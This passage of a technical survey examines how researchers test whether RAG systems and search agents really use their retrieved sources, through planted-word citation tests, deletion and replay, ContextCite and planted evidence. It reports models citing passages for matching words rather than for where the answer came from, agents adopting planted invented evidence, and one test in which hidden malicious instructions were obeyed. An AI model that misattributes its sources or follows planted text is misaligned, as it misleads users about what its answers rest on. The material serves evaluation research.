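$$\max(0,\; c+s-1) \;\le\; b \;\le\; \min(c, s).$$

On BrowseComp, MiniMax M2.5 had a pass@4 of 44.5% closed-book and 73.0% with search, so $b$ lies between 17.5% and 44.5%. It could therefore solve from memory between 24% and 61% of the questions that it solved with search. A tester with the results for each question could calculate the exact figure.

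If a model answers a question correctly both with and without search, we still can't tell whether the answer it gave with search came from the documents or from memory, since either could have produced it. A question it answers correctly only with search is better evidence that the documents mattered. Even so, a page might have helped by triggering recall of something the model learned in training, and the page it cites might not be the one that helped.

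Questions about recent facts leave much less doubt that a model uses what it retrieves. GPT 5.4 averaged 43.2% on LiveBrowseComp with search and under 2% without, so memory alone could likely have supplied fewer than one in twenty of its correct answers. Nearly all the others must have depended at least partly on what it retrieved. But this result doesn't extend to questions the model can answer from memory. The same model could rely on retrieved documents when asked about an obscure film from March 2026 and still answer from memory when asked where Britney Spears was born.

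## Editing single passages in a fixed context

To test one citation rather than a system's average, a tester can edit a single passage and keep the question and the other passages the same. If the answer or citation then changes more than it would between two identical runs, the edit caused the change. The kind of edit determines what this shows about the source of the answer.

### Planting words from the answer

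Wallat and colleagues tested whether citations follow the wording of a claim. They gave Command R+ questions from Natural Questions, with five passages for each, and recorded which passages it cited for each statement. They then copied one of those statements, usually two to four tokens long, into a different passage and ran the model again. The copied phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", gave no information about the question, and the originally cited passage was still in the input. If the model now cited the altered passage for that statement, they took this as a sign of post-rationalization.

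When the statement was planted in a random passage, the model cited that passage in 12% of cases. The rate was 57% for passages the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else. Matching words alone can't explain the model's choices, because it would then have cited random passages about as often as relevant ones.

These percentages cover only the reruns in which the original statement reappeared. The 12%, for instance, is 116 of 936 such reruns, out of about 1,344 in total. Editing a passage can change the wording of an answer, and the statement reappeared in only 63 to 70% of reruns.

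### A control without the planted words

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (September 2026), Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model had to end every sentence with exactly one citation. For each sentence, software picked the four consecutive words with the most characters, added them to the end of another passage and ran the model again. The software then found the new sentence that best matched the old one and checked which passage the new sentence cited.

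One question was who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model answered "Heath Ledger" and cited the article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, which had mentioned neither the actor nor the film. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the context.

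A raw rate counts every citation of an altered passage, including any that the model would have made without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore subtract the rate from a control run that leaves those words out:

$$\text{Attr} = P(\text{cite} \mid \text{planted}) - P(\text{cite} \mid \text{control}).$$

The control rate depends on where the words go:

- If they go into a retrieved passage that the answer did not cite, the control rate is 0. Taking the words out restores the original input, and the model, which always picks its most probable next token, then repeats its original answer.
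- If they go into a passage borrowed from another question, the model might cite the newcomer even without them. This happened in 17 of 7,625 control runs, or 0.2%.
- If they go into a passage that the answer already cites for another sentence, and the tester counts a citation anywhere in the answer, the control rate is 100%, because the tester chose only passages that the model was already citing.

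The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in percent. QAMPARI contains questions that each have many answers. HAGRID pairs questions with answers that a language model wrote from Wikipedia passages and people then rated. RAGTruth uses text from the web.

| Dataset | Uncited passage, Attr | Borrowed passage, Attr | Already cited passage, raw rate | Already cited passage, Attr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
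| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 10.8 | 84.1 | −15.9 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 4.4 | 78.9 | −21.1 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 7.6 | 82.0 | −18.0 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 2.1 | 89.6 | −10.4 |

The raw rates of 79 to 90% do not measure post-rationalization. On Natural Questions, the model cited the altered passage in all 69 answers before the planting and in 58 after it, so the edit removed 11 citations and added none. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations for the claim whose words they had planted, the control rate fell to almost 0 and the attributable rate became positive, at 10.6 to 19.7%. Only the RAGTruth figure, 10.6%, comes from enough questions to be reliable.

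This problem does not affect the 55% that Wallat and colleagues found for passages cited for something else, because they also looked for citations of the selected statement.

### Why 57% and 14% are not comparable

Both figures describe words planted in a relevant but uncited passage, on questions from Natural Questions. They do not show that Command R+ post-rationalizes four times as often as Qwen. Nor do they show that the control removed most of the effect, since the control rate for this kind of passage is 0 and Qwen's 14% was therefore not reduced.

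Wallat and colleagues calculated their 57% only from reruns in which the original statement reappeared, while Khan and Bhuyan counted every case. Khan and Bhuyan object to this filter because the four words appeared in 60 to 74% of answers even when nothing was planted, so their reappearance doesn't show that the planting had an effect. If the runs that Wallat and colleagues excluded contained no moved citations, the 57% would fall to about 36 to 40% over all runs.

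The citation rules also differed. Command R+ can cite several documents for one phrase, and in one example it cited three for a book's title. It can therefore add the altered passage and keep its original citation. Qwen had to cite exactly one passage, so citing a different passage always meant dropping the original. The models, the planted words and the methods of selecting passages differed too, and no one has varied these one at a time. Even for Qwen alone, the rate of post-rationalization varied fivefold between datasets.

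### Agents trained on final answers

Khan and Bhuyan also tested Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, three agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning. They switched off the agents' search tools and gave every model the same five passages, so differences in searching could not affect the result. The table shows how often, in percent, each model's citation followed words planted in an uncited passage.

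| Dataset | Qwen | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

The samples were large enough to detect a shift of about seven points with 80% probability, and no shift that large appeared. The results rule out large improvements more firmly than large deteriorations. None of the twelve 95% confidence intervals includes a seven-point improvement, but three include a seven-point deterioration, and the interval for Search-R1 on QAMPARI extends to 9.7 points worse. The only significant difference was on RAGTruth, where R-Search's rate was 3.0 points higher than Qwen's. That difference was no longer significant when the researchers planted words in borrowed passages or counted citations anywhere in the answer.

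Training unsurprisingly left citations unchanged, since none of the rewards scored the link between a sentence and its source. But the experiment does not show how these agents cite when they run their own searches. They had learned a different format, and Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of QAMPARI questions, against 37% for Qwen. In the tests by Rousseau and colleagues, which used other prompts, Search-R1 never declined. The rates cover only the questions each model answered in the required format.

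### What a moved citation shows

Khan and Bhuyan conclude that a citation in their setting marks where an answer's words appear rather than where the answer came from. The test supports this for the citations that moved, but does not show that the answers came from memory. Qwen may have read Ledger's name in the article about him and then chosen the citation by looking for matching words. The table lists the possibilities for an answer that originally cited passage 1.

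| The answer came from | The model picks citations by | The original citation is | The citation moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage 1 | Support for the claim | Faithful | No |
| Passage 1 | Matching words | Faithful, but unreliably so | Often |
| Memory | Support for the claim | Correct but unfaithful | No |
| Memory | Matching words | Unfaithful | Often |

Whether the citation moves depends on how the model picks citations, not on where it got the answer. A model that answered everything from memory and then chose sources that support its claims would pass the test, even though none of its citations would be faithful. Khan and Bhuyan suggest penalising agents during training when their citations follow planted words. That would probably discourage word matching, but an agent could avoid the penalty without reading any more than before.

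Some moved citations may also be defensible. The prompt told the model to use only the numbered passages, and after the planting, the altered passage does contain some of the claim's words. The Batman summary mentions the Joker, so a lenient reader might accept "Heath Ledger plays the" as weak support. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this possibility but have not checked by hand how often it applies. They also always put the planted words at the end of the passage, so a preference for text in that position could contribute to the moves.

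### Removing, replacing and copying a passage

In CUE-R (April 2026), Jain and Vedam gave a model five passages and asked for an answer, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a list of the passages it relied on. They then edited one passage by removing it, replacing it with one that does not support the answer, or adding a second copy. Where possible, they chose a passage that the model had listed and that HotpotQA's annotators had marked as supporting the answer.

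They compared the runs on four measures. One is whether the answer is correct, and another is the share of listed passages whose titles match the annotators' choices. Confidence error is the distance between the stated confidence and 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one. The fourth, trace divergence, combines changes in the model's behaviour:

$$D = 0.5\,d(E, E') + 0.3\,\mathbb{1}[y \neq y'] + 0.2\,|c - c'|.$$

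$E$ and $E'$ are the passages that the model lists before and after the edit, and $d$ is the share of the listed passages that appear in only one of the two lists. The middle term adds 0.3 if the answer $y$ changes, and $c$ is the confidence. The table gives results for 200 HotpotQA questions with Qwen-3 8B and 100 with GPT-5.2.

| Edit | Qwen correct | Qwen's listed passages match | Qwen's confidence error | Qwen's divergence | GPT-5.2 correct |
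|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 82.3% | 0.422 | 0 | 69% |
| Remove | 28.5% | 39.2% | 0.639 | 0.632 | 48% |
| Replace | 27.0% | 35.3% | 0.667 | 0.637 | 49% |
| Copy | 58.5% | 84.5% | 0.424 | 0.074 | 67% |

The fall in accuracy is good evidence that these passages mattered. Replacing a passage lowered accuracy about as much as removing it, so the shorter input does not explain the fall. In a separate run without any passages, Qwen got 22% right. Removing one well-chosen passage therefore eliminated roughly four fifths of the accuracy gain from all five. Qwen got 35.4% of about 99 questions right whether the replacement was random, similar to the question or similar to the original passage. On 100 questions from 2WikiMultihopQA, removing a passage lowered Qwen's accuracy less, from 54% to 39%.

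The divergence scores are harder to interpret, because the method partly determines the result for removals. Suppose the model lists passages 1 and 2. Once the tester removes passage 1, the model cannot list it again, so $d$ is at least 1/2 and $D$ at least 0.25, even if the answer and confidence stay the same. If the model had listed only passage 1, $D$ would be at least 0.5. Much of the 0.632 may come from this effect rather than from a change in how the model used its evidence. Jain and Vedam describe their results as sensitivity to edits, not as causal contributions in the strongest sense.

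### Passages that interact

Multi-step questions complicate these tests because the effect of removing one passage can depend on which others remain. Jain and Vedam studied pairs of supporting passages on 51 questions, scoring answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing one passage lowered F1 by 0.205 on average, removing the other lowered it by 0.186, and removing both lowered it by 0.493, more than the 0.391 expected if the two effects simply added up.

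The average combines opposite patterns. When a question needs both passages, removing either one causes the full loss, and removing the other as well adds nothing. When either passage is enough, as in the *Animorphs* example, only removing both causes a loss. The joint loss exceeded the larger single loss by only 0.046 on average, so the larger loss averaged 0.447 and the smaller one −0.056. The negative average means that removing a supporting passage sometimes improved the answer.

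Documents that repeat a fact cause the same problem. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a report that says 92% of voters saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The figure appears in a chart and a sentence on page 7, and again in a chart and a sentence on page 34. For 19.5% of 154 questions about long documents, they found a copy of a needed fact outside the annotated location. In a larger sample, this was true of 14 of the 26 questions about financial reports.

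Yuan and colleagues then covered the annotated location with a grey box and asked the questions again. When the fact appeared in more than one place, the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept 86% of its correct answers. With every known copy covered, it kept 31%. Across four models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, 41 to 56% of correct answers stayed correct when only the annotated location was covered, but not when every known copy was. A tester who covered only the annotated location would have concluded that these answers didn't depend on it. The samples contained only 25 to 32 correct answers per model, and the researchers selected questions whose facts had copies, so the percentages do not apply to documents in general.

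As Yuan and colleagues point out, covering every copy still doesn't show which one the model used, so it cannot show whether a citation of page 7 or page 34 is faithful.

### Estimating the effect of every passage at once

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, delete many parts of the input at random and use regression to work out how much each contributed. They call this "contributive" attribution, as opposed to the "corroborative" kind, which looks only for support. The method has four steps:

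1. Split the input into sources, usually sentences.
2. Delete a random selection of them, with each as likely to stay as to go, and calculate the probability $p$ that the model gives to its original answer. Repeat this many times.
3. Convert each probability to a logit, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which can take any value, whereas a probability must stay between 0 and 1.
4. Fit the formula $b + w_1v_1 + \dots + w_dv_d$ to the logits, where $v_i$ is 1 if source $i$ stayed and 0 if it went. The weight $w_i$ is the source's score.

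In an invented example, pages 1 and 2 of a company handbook each give the leave allowance as 28 days, and the model doesn't know this figure without them. Page 3 is about parking and doesn't affect the answer, so the table leaves it out.

| Page 1 | Page 2 | Probability of "28 days" | Logit | Fitted logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | Deleted | 0.018 | −4 | −2.25 |
| Kept | Deleted | 0.953 | 3 | 1.25 |
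| Deleted | Kept | 0.953 | 3 | 1.25 |
| Kept | Kept | 0.953 | 3 | 4.75 |

Ordinary least squares gives $b = -2.25$ and weights of 3.5 for page 1, 3.5 for page 2, and 0 for page 3. Deleting one page at a time would have given pages 1 and 2 no credit. The regression credits them because some random deletions remove both. But if only page 1 had contained the figure, its weight would have been 7, so a copy on another page halves its weight. The fitted logits also differ from the true ones by 1.75 in every row, because a sum of separate effects cannot represent the fact that either page alone is enough.

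Yuan and colleagues observed this when they ran ContextCite with the small model Qwen3-4B. A passage whose fact was repeated in other passages scored about a third as high as one whose fact appeared only once, and all the copies together scored about as much as a single passage would have. Someone who checked citations against these scores could wrongly reject a citation because the score was split among its source and the copies.

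Real inputs have many more sources. Cohen-Wang and colleagues explained an answer by Llama-3-8B about Antarctic weather using only 32 random deletions, although the input had 98 sentences. Ordinary regression has no unique solution when there are more weights than measurements, so they use a variant called LASSO, which penalises large weights and sets most of them to 0. LASSO works well when only a few sources matter, and here two sentences accounted for most of the answer.

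The best evidence for the method comes from tests in which the researchers know what caused the output. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid malicious instructions in the input and the model followed them, ContextCite ranked the instructions as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. But a hidden instruction is an unusually strong and isolated cause, so ordinary evidence is probably harder to trace.

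If the model remembers the answer, every logit may already be high and every weight close to 0. Those weights show that the model didn't need the documents, but under overdetermination it may still have used them. The logit scale can also exaggerate small effects. A passage that raises a probability from 0.99 to 0.999 gets a weight of 2.3, even though the model would almost certainly give the same answer without it. The method also needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial products do not provide.

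Recent work has mostly tried to reduce the computation that attribution requires. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates the effect of removing each source in turn, partly by using a smaller model as a stand-in. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) predicts the effects of deletions from attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces answers back through conversations of several turns. In its tests, ContextCite needed 64 model runs per attribution and an attention-based method needed one, but on one benchmark ContextCite was more accurate for two of the four models. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many model calls are enough to approximate, with a mathematical guarantee, all the effects of removing one source at a time. In the handbook example, even a perfect approximation of those effects would give pages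 1 and 2 a score of 0.

### Partial evidence and confident errors

The effects of removing or adding passages are easiest to interpret if more relevant evidence always brings a model closer to a well-founded answer. *Anchored Confabulation* (Lathkar, 2026) reports an exception in which one correct fact makes a model more confident in wrong answers. In the experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given 160 three-step questions from MuSiQue, along with the retrieved passages and none, one, two or three of the correct intermediate answers.

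Lathkar's measure compares 99 questions on which a more expensive retrieval system had done better with 61 on which it had not. It is the probability that a random question from the group of 99 gets a more confident answer than a random question from the group of 61. A value of 0.5 means that confidence is unrelated to the grouping, not that half the answers are wrong. Above 0.5, the model tends to answer more confidently on the questions where the more expensive system had done better.

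| Correct facts added | Measure |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.613 |
| 1 | 0.656 |
| 2 | 0.595 |
| 3 | 0.536 |

Lathkar argues that one confirmed step commits the model to filling in the others from memory. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The groups stayed the same while the answers changed, so the model may have become more confident on some questions because the added fact helped it get them right. The software also scored confidence partly by the number of names in an answer, which an added fact can increase. The rise of 0.043 is about the size of the standard error of a single value, by a common approximation, although reusing the same questions makes the comparison more precise than that suggests.

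The pattern also did not hold generally. One added fact produced no rise on two-step or four-step questions, or with Llama-3.1-8B. With Claude Haiku, the measure peaked at two facts. Lathkar explains these differences with a threshold that depends on question length and model strength, but the explanation's prediction for six-step questions has not been tested.

The results from Jain and Vedam can be used to roughly check the simpler claim that some evidence can be worse than none. Qwen's confidence error on HotpotQA was 0.676 with no passages, 0.639 with one important passage missing and about 0.42 with all five, so partial evidence was slightly better than nothing. HotpotQA questions mostly take two steps, and Lathkar also found no rise for two-step questions. But Qwen did not lower its confidence enough when the passage was missing. At the same accuracy, a model that always stated a confidence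 of 0.85 would have had an error of 0.65, close to Qwen's 0.639.

Lathkar predicts that systems that retrieve in several rounds will be prone to confident errors after the first round of a three-step question, because search agents hold partial evidence for much of a run. In the direct test, which used GPT-4o, the measure fell from round to round.

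## Changing the evidence partway through a search

The tests in the previous section gave the model a fixed set of passages. A search agent decides what to read next, so a document can lead it to the answer by prompting a query, even if nothing from that document appears in the answer. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) gives an example in which an agent had to name the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. The agent first found a passage that identifies the governor as Linda Lingle but does not mention her party, so a model that had only this passage could not answer from it. But the agent put Lingle's name in its next query, which returned a passage that gives her party.

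Deleting the first passage from the finished log would probably not change the answer, because the later passage would still be there. In the terms of *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026), the first passage has almost no direct effect on the answer but a large total effect, because it changes what a later step does. To measure the total effect, a tester has to delete the passage and let the agent continue from that point, generating new queries.

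### Deleting a document and replaying the run

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a sample of 1,000 HotpotQA questions. The agent could search up to four times and read at most ten paragraphs from Wikipedia after each search. The method has four steps:

1. Run the agent on a question and log everything.
2. Choose one document that the agent read at one step, and delete it from the list of results.
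3. Keep the log up to that step, and let the agent continue from there with the remaining documents.
4. Compare the new run with the original. Then repeat for every document at every step.

The comparison uses three differences, each positive if the document helped:

$$\Delta_{\text{answer}} = \mathrm{F1}_{\text{original}} - \mathrm{F1}_{\text{replay}}$$

$$\Delta_{\text{query}} = \mathrm{nDCG}_{\text{original}} - \mathrm{nDCG}_{\text{replay}}$$

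$$\Delta_{\text{effort}} = \text{turns}_{\text{replay}} - \text{turns}_{\text{original}}$$

F1 again scores the final answer, while nDCG, which also runs from 0 to 1, is high when the agent's next query returns the question's supporting documents near the top. The researchers rescale each difference so that its lowest observed value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1, then add the three. With the ranges they observed, the sum is

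$$1.4 + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta_{\text{answer}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta_{\text{query}} + \tfrac{1}{5}\Delta_{\text{effort}}.$$

A document that changes nothing therefore scores 1.4. If deleting the Lingle passage turned a right answer into a wrong one, lowered the next query's nDCG by 0.6 and added a turn, the passage would score 1.4 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 2.4. One extra turn adds as much to the score as a loss of 0.4 in F1, so a document can score above 1.4 even if the agent gives the same answer without it.

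Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then measured each document's "static" usefulness by giving a model only the question and that document. They counted a document as useful if the model's answer was better than its answer with no document. The table gives the results for 23,322 deletions.

| | Deletion made the run worse | No net change, or deletion made it better |
|---|---|---|
| Useful alone | 262 (1.1%) | 508 (2.2%) |
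| Not useful alone | 8,331 (35.7%) | 14,221 (61.0%) |

The rank correlation between the two kinds of usefulness was −0.026, where 0 means no relation. The researchers call the 35.7% "bridge" documents and conclude that about a third of what the agent read was "causally load bearing while looking useless to a static reader". As a check, they replaced the static measure with the search system's score for each document and excluded the 59% of cases in which the system's two scoring methods disagreed. The share of bridge documents was then 27.2%.

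### How many documents the agent needed

These two percentages add little to the correlation because they depend mainly on how often deletions made the run worse. Few documents were useful alone, and 36.9% of all deletions made the run worse, so two unrelated measures would have produced a bridge share of 35.6%. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that the larger percentage adds little but consider the 27.2% stronger evidence. The same calculation predicts 27.1% for that figure.

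The agent probably didn't need that large a share of the documents. It amounts to nearly four in a list of ten, whereas most HotpotQA questions rely on two articles. The method counts every deletion that scores above 1.4, however small the change, and the paper doesn't separate deletions that helped from those that had no effect. Because the median score is exactly 1.4, up to half of all deletions could have helped.

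Deleting a document raised F1 by 0.02 and the next query's nDCG by 0.05 on average, though runs took 0.13 turns longer. The average combined score was 1.391, so by this measure the typical document was very slightly harmful. If every answer were simply right or wrong, the mean and spread of the differences in F1 would imply that deletion changed 7.4% of answers from right to wrong and 9.6% from wrong to right.

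An agent that reacted haphazardly to any disturbance would produce a similar pattern. The researchers tried to reduce random variation by always choosing the most probable next token and using the same hardware. They did not report any replays without a deletion, which would have shown how much variation remained. They argue that the remaining variation is unlikely to affect results from tens of thousands of observations. A large sample cancels random errors in an average, but not in a count of scores above a threshold. Suppose that no document mattered, but three quarters of replays drifted at random, and half of those drifted for the worse. About 37% of documents would then score above 1.4, regardless of sample size.

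Random variation would also push the correlation towards 0, so the low correlation does not show that static usefulness is unrelated to what an agent needs. The static measure is also weak, since its average F1 was 0.017 with a document and 0.012 without, and only 3.3% of the documents improved the answer.

Supposedly deterministic runs can differ. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that tiny rounding differences can reverse the order of two tokens with nearly equal probabilities, after which the texts diverge. Across twelve combinations of hardware and batch size, this made a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics test vary with a standard deviation of up to 9%. In *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026), a study of three models using tools in Polish, only 100 of 180 repeated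 pairs had identical output, although one complete rerun reproduced all 80 of its trajectories. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues avoided variation between types of hardware, but not necessarily variation from other sources.

Even in a perfectly repeatable replay, deleting a document also shortens the input and moves the documents below it, which could itself affect the answer. *IG-Search* (2026) rewards agents for searches that make the right answer more likely than it would be with a substitute for the retrieved documents. Agents trained with random documents as the substitute averaged 43.0% exact matches, compared with 40.3% for those trained with an empty space. The paper attributes this gap to the difference in length. Replacing the Lingle passage with an unrelated one of similar length would therefore be a useful control in a replay.

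Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also limit their claims to one model, one prompt and one search system, since another model might read the same passage differently. Their experiment shows how to detect bridge documents, but it does not reliably estimate how common they are.

### Names carried into the next query

If bridge documents work as the Lingle passage did, the agent should reuse useful names from documents in its queries. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used software to find the people, places and things named in the search results, then checked which names appeared in the agent's next query. Names found mostly in documents that support the answer appeared there 6.1% of the time, while names found only in other documents appeared 1.5% of the time, about a quarter as often. The comparison covers 227,139 observations, and the ratio was nearly the same in an earlier trial with 300 questions.

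The agent therefore tends to search for relevant names. This does not show that it got them from the documents, because the comparison uses the original runs, in which nothing was deleted. The method as described also counts names already in the question, such as Hawaii. An agent can also supply a name from memory, as many agents in *LiveBrowseComp* seem to have done.

The link to bridge documents is weaker still. Names in bridge documents appeared in the next query 3.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% for names in documents that neither measure found useful. The researchers attribute this to the many irrelevant names in bridge documents, which lower the average. But among relevant names alone, the rate was 5.1% for bridge documents and 6.2% for documents that were useful by both measures, the reverse of what they had predicted. They call the result inconclusive, partly because the second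 group had only 321 observations.

### Supplying a passage that the agent missed

A tester can also give an agent evidence it would otherwise have missed. In *Programmatic Search Agents*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied a search tool that retrieves web pages and passes on only one extract from each. They ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with this tool on questions from BrowseComp-Plus and identified 370 passages that supported the answer or one of the question's clues. All of these passages were among the candidates the tool selected from, but it never showed the agent 42.7% of them.

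Qian and colleagues replayed each run up to the first point where the tool had left out such a passage. They then continued it twice, once with the original search results and once with the missing passage replacing the extract from the same page. The query, the pages and the number of extracts stayed the same.

| What the original results contained | Pairs | Correct with original results | Correct with the swap | Later searches |
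|---|---|---|---|---|
| No supporting passage | 30 | 63.3% | 80.0% | 10.7 → 3.9 |
| Some, but not all | 25 | 88.0% | 88.0% | not given |
| All pairs | 55 | 74.5% | 83.6% | 9.7 → 6.4 |

The overall gain of 9.1 points could be due to chance, because its 95% confidence interval (−1.8 to 20.0) includes zero. For runs whose original results contained no supporting passage, the interval is 3.3 to 33.3, but the gain is only five more correct answers out of 30. All five come from the first of two batches of questions, which the researchers combined after seeing the results. In the second batch, eight of eleven answers were correct with or without the swap.

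The drop in searching is more convincing because it appeared in both batches. Agents that received the missing passage stopped searching much sooner, so its content probably affected what they did next. But the experiment doesn't show that they took their answers from it, because an agent that already suspected the answer might have treated the passage as confirmation and stopped there.

### Covering the evidence an agent chose

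In *Learning to Seek Evidence*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) removed the evidence an agent had chosen to rely on. Their agent, built on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, estimates the probability that a chest X-ray shows a condition such as a collapsed lung. It can call a tool that picks out a region of the image and returns a score, which the agent combines with its own estimate. In 77 cases where the agent had used this evidence, the researchers covered the region and ran the agent again.

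They measured the results with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 if the condition is present and 0 if not), so a lower score is better. Covering the region raised the score from 0.441 to 0.470. Huang and colleagues conclude that the region was "causally integral" to the agent's decisions.

The evidence for this is thin. An agent that always answered 50% would score 0.25, so this one did badly even with the region visible. The paper gives no confidence interval and reports no test of the agent with a random region covered. In a test of the tool alone, covering the region that human annotators had marked lowered its score by 0.133, and covering a random region lowered it by 0.084. Damage to the image in general could therefore account for much of the agent's loss. It is also unclear what the researchers covered, because the 77 cases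 come from a version of the agent whose evidence the paper elsewhere describes as "non-visual".

Another result from the same paper matters more for search agents. When Huang and colleagues covered the region that the tool itself had picked, the tool's score didn't change, because it picked the next best region instead. A search agent that loses a page can likewise find another with the same fact. This is a form of overdetermination in which the second source enters the run only after the tester has removed the first. Counting turns, as Mukhopadhyay and colleagues do, can reveal it if the agent needs an extra search to find the replacement.

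### Planting evidence at the start

Early evidence can shape everything an agent does afterwards. Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DEEPREWIND* with Open Deep Research, an open-source system that searches the web and writes reports. For each question, a model wrote a claim that evidence could support or contradict. Before the system began its search, the researchers planted invented evidence for the claim, against it, or on a side issue.

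The table shows GPT-4o's results, in percent, on two benchmarks of 100 tasks each. Precision is the share of a report's findings that match the reference findings, and recall is the share of reference findings that the report includes. The last column gives the share of runs that did not adopt the planted position before finding independent support on the web.

| Planted evidence | DRBench precision | DRBench recall | LiveDRBench precision | LiveDRBench recall | Resisted |
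|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8 | 16.2 | 51.4 | 13.8 | |
| For the claim | 53.2 | 14.6 | 48.8 | 12.1 | 43.8 |
| Against the claim | 52.1 | 13.5 | 47.6 | 11.0 | 38.2 |
| Side issue | 54.7 | 15.3 | 50.2 | 12.9 | 61.2 |

When the planted evidence was against the claim, the agent adopted the planted position without independent support in about 62% of runs. Some of those runs might have reached that position without the planted evidence, and the paper gives no comparable rate for runs without it. The fall in precision and recall does have a proper baseline, and planted evidence for or against the claim lowered all four scores by more than they typically varied between runs.

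The drops of 1.6 to 3.8 points in those two conditions look small next to the adoption rates. The scoring may understate the damage because it excludes planted evidence that web pages don't independently support. The agent may also have corrected itself later. Either way, an agent that adopts a planted claim has responded to what it read but trusted it too readily. Abaskohi and colleagues built a control layer that can delay or undo such commitments, and it raised resistance to evidence against the claim from 38.2% to 76.0%.

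### What a replay costs

A full set of deletions requires many replays. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran more than 20 for each question, even though their agent searched at most four times. They consider the method to require far too much computation for use during training. A product that reads hundreds of pages for one report would need hundreds of replays, most of them long.

One replay per document may not be enough either. Suppose an agent succeeds 70% of the time with a document and 60% without it. If the runs are independent, a tester needs about 180 pairs of runs to estimate this 10-point difference with a standard error of 5 points.

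Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, reduce the cost by replaying only a random selection of an agent's decisions. They return to a saved point, run the agent's chosen action and an alternative, and let the same model finish both runs. For each decision, a separate predictor first guesses the difference $d$ between the two final scores. If $q$ is the probability of replaying the decision and $D$ is the difference observed in a replay, their estimate is

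$$\hat{\Delta} = d + \frac{S}{q}(D - d),$$

where $S$ is 1 if they replayed the decision and 0 if not. The division by $q$ makes the estimates right on average, but single estimates can be far off. With a guess of 0.1, a replay probability of 1 in 20 and an observed difference of 1, the estimate is 0.1 + 20 × 0.9 = 18.1, although the true value cannot exceed 1. In an artificial environment where the researchers could calculate the exact values, the correction reduced the typical error from 0.116 to 0.067. Even with this selective approach, training used about twice the computation of training on final results alone.

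*LOTAPO* (2026) avoids replay. It replaces one search and its results with a deletion marker in the finished log, then measures the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. This takes much less compute than replay, but it leaves the later searches unchanged. In the Hawaii example, the passage naming Lingle's party would still be in the log, so the search that found her name would get little credit.

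### Repeating a search on the live web

A replay is a fair comparison only if both runs start from the same state. Meng and colleagues save the state of the tools, counters and random-number generators, record which search index was used, and warn that live services need to be isolated or replaced with a reproducible substitute. Saving the original search results isn't enough, because an agent that has lost a document may write queries that the original run never made. To answer those queries, the tester needs the search engine and web pages as they were during the original run.

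On the live web, replaying a search an hour later may return different pages even if nobody has deleted anything. Fixed collections, such as the Wikipedia index used by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, avoid this problem but leave out much of what makes the web difficult, including new pages and changing rankings. Abaskohi and colleagues searched the live web, so they compared averages over independent runs, noting that the hosted models might also respond differently each time. Their results varied slightly more on LiveDRBench, which they attribute to changing web content. Averages over runs can show that early evidence affects an agent's reports, but not which document a particular claim depended on.

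The tester must also decide how long a deletion lasts. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) points out that the effect of an intervention depends on which interventions follow it. If the tester removes the Lingle passage from only one list of results, the agent might find it again in the next search, and the deletion would seem to have little effect. Removing it from every later list as well would show whether the agent could manage without it.

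## Reversing the evidence when the right response is known

Deleting or planting a passage during a search can show that an agent's behaviour changes, but the tester often doesn't know how it should change. Zhang and Li designed an experiment in which the tester knows the right response to every edit in advance. Their agents analyse data files rather than search for documents, so the results don't measure how well search agents use their sources, but much of the design could work for documents too.

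### Building the altered data

Most of the questions come from BAISBench, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about the findings of published single-cell studies, which measure how active each gene is in individual cells. For each question, Zhang and Li first chose a reference statistic, a calculation that identifies the answer the data support. For the earlier question about endothelial cells, the statistic is a gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average in all other cells. PECAM1 has the largest difference of the four answer choices, so the data support the benchmark's answer.

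A single statistic could settle only 22 of the 193 questions. The researchers dropped four of these because the data did not support the benchmark's own answer, which left 18 questions from 13 studies. They then made three altered versions of the data for each question:

- The null version keeps the support for the answer. It reorders the cells and genes and renames the donors.
- The withdrawal version removes the support, for example by deleting PECAM1.
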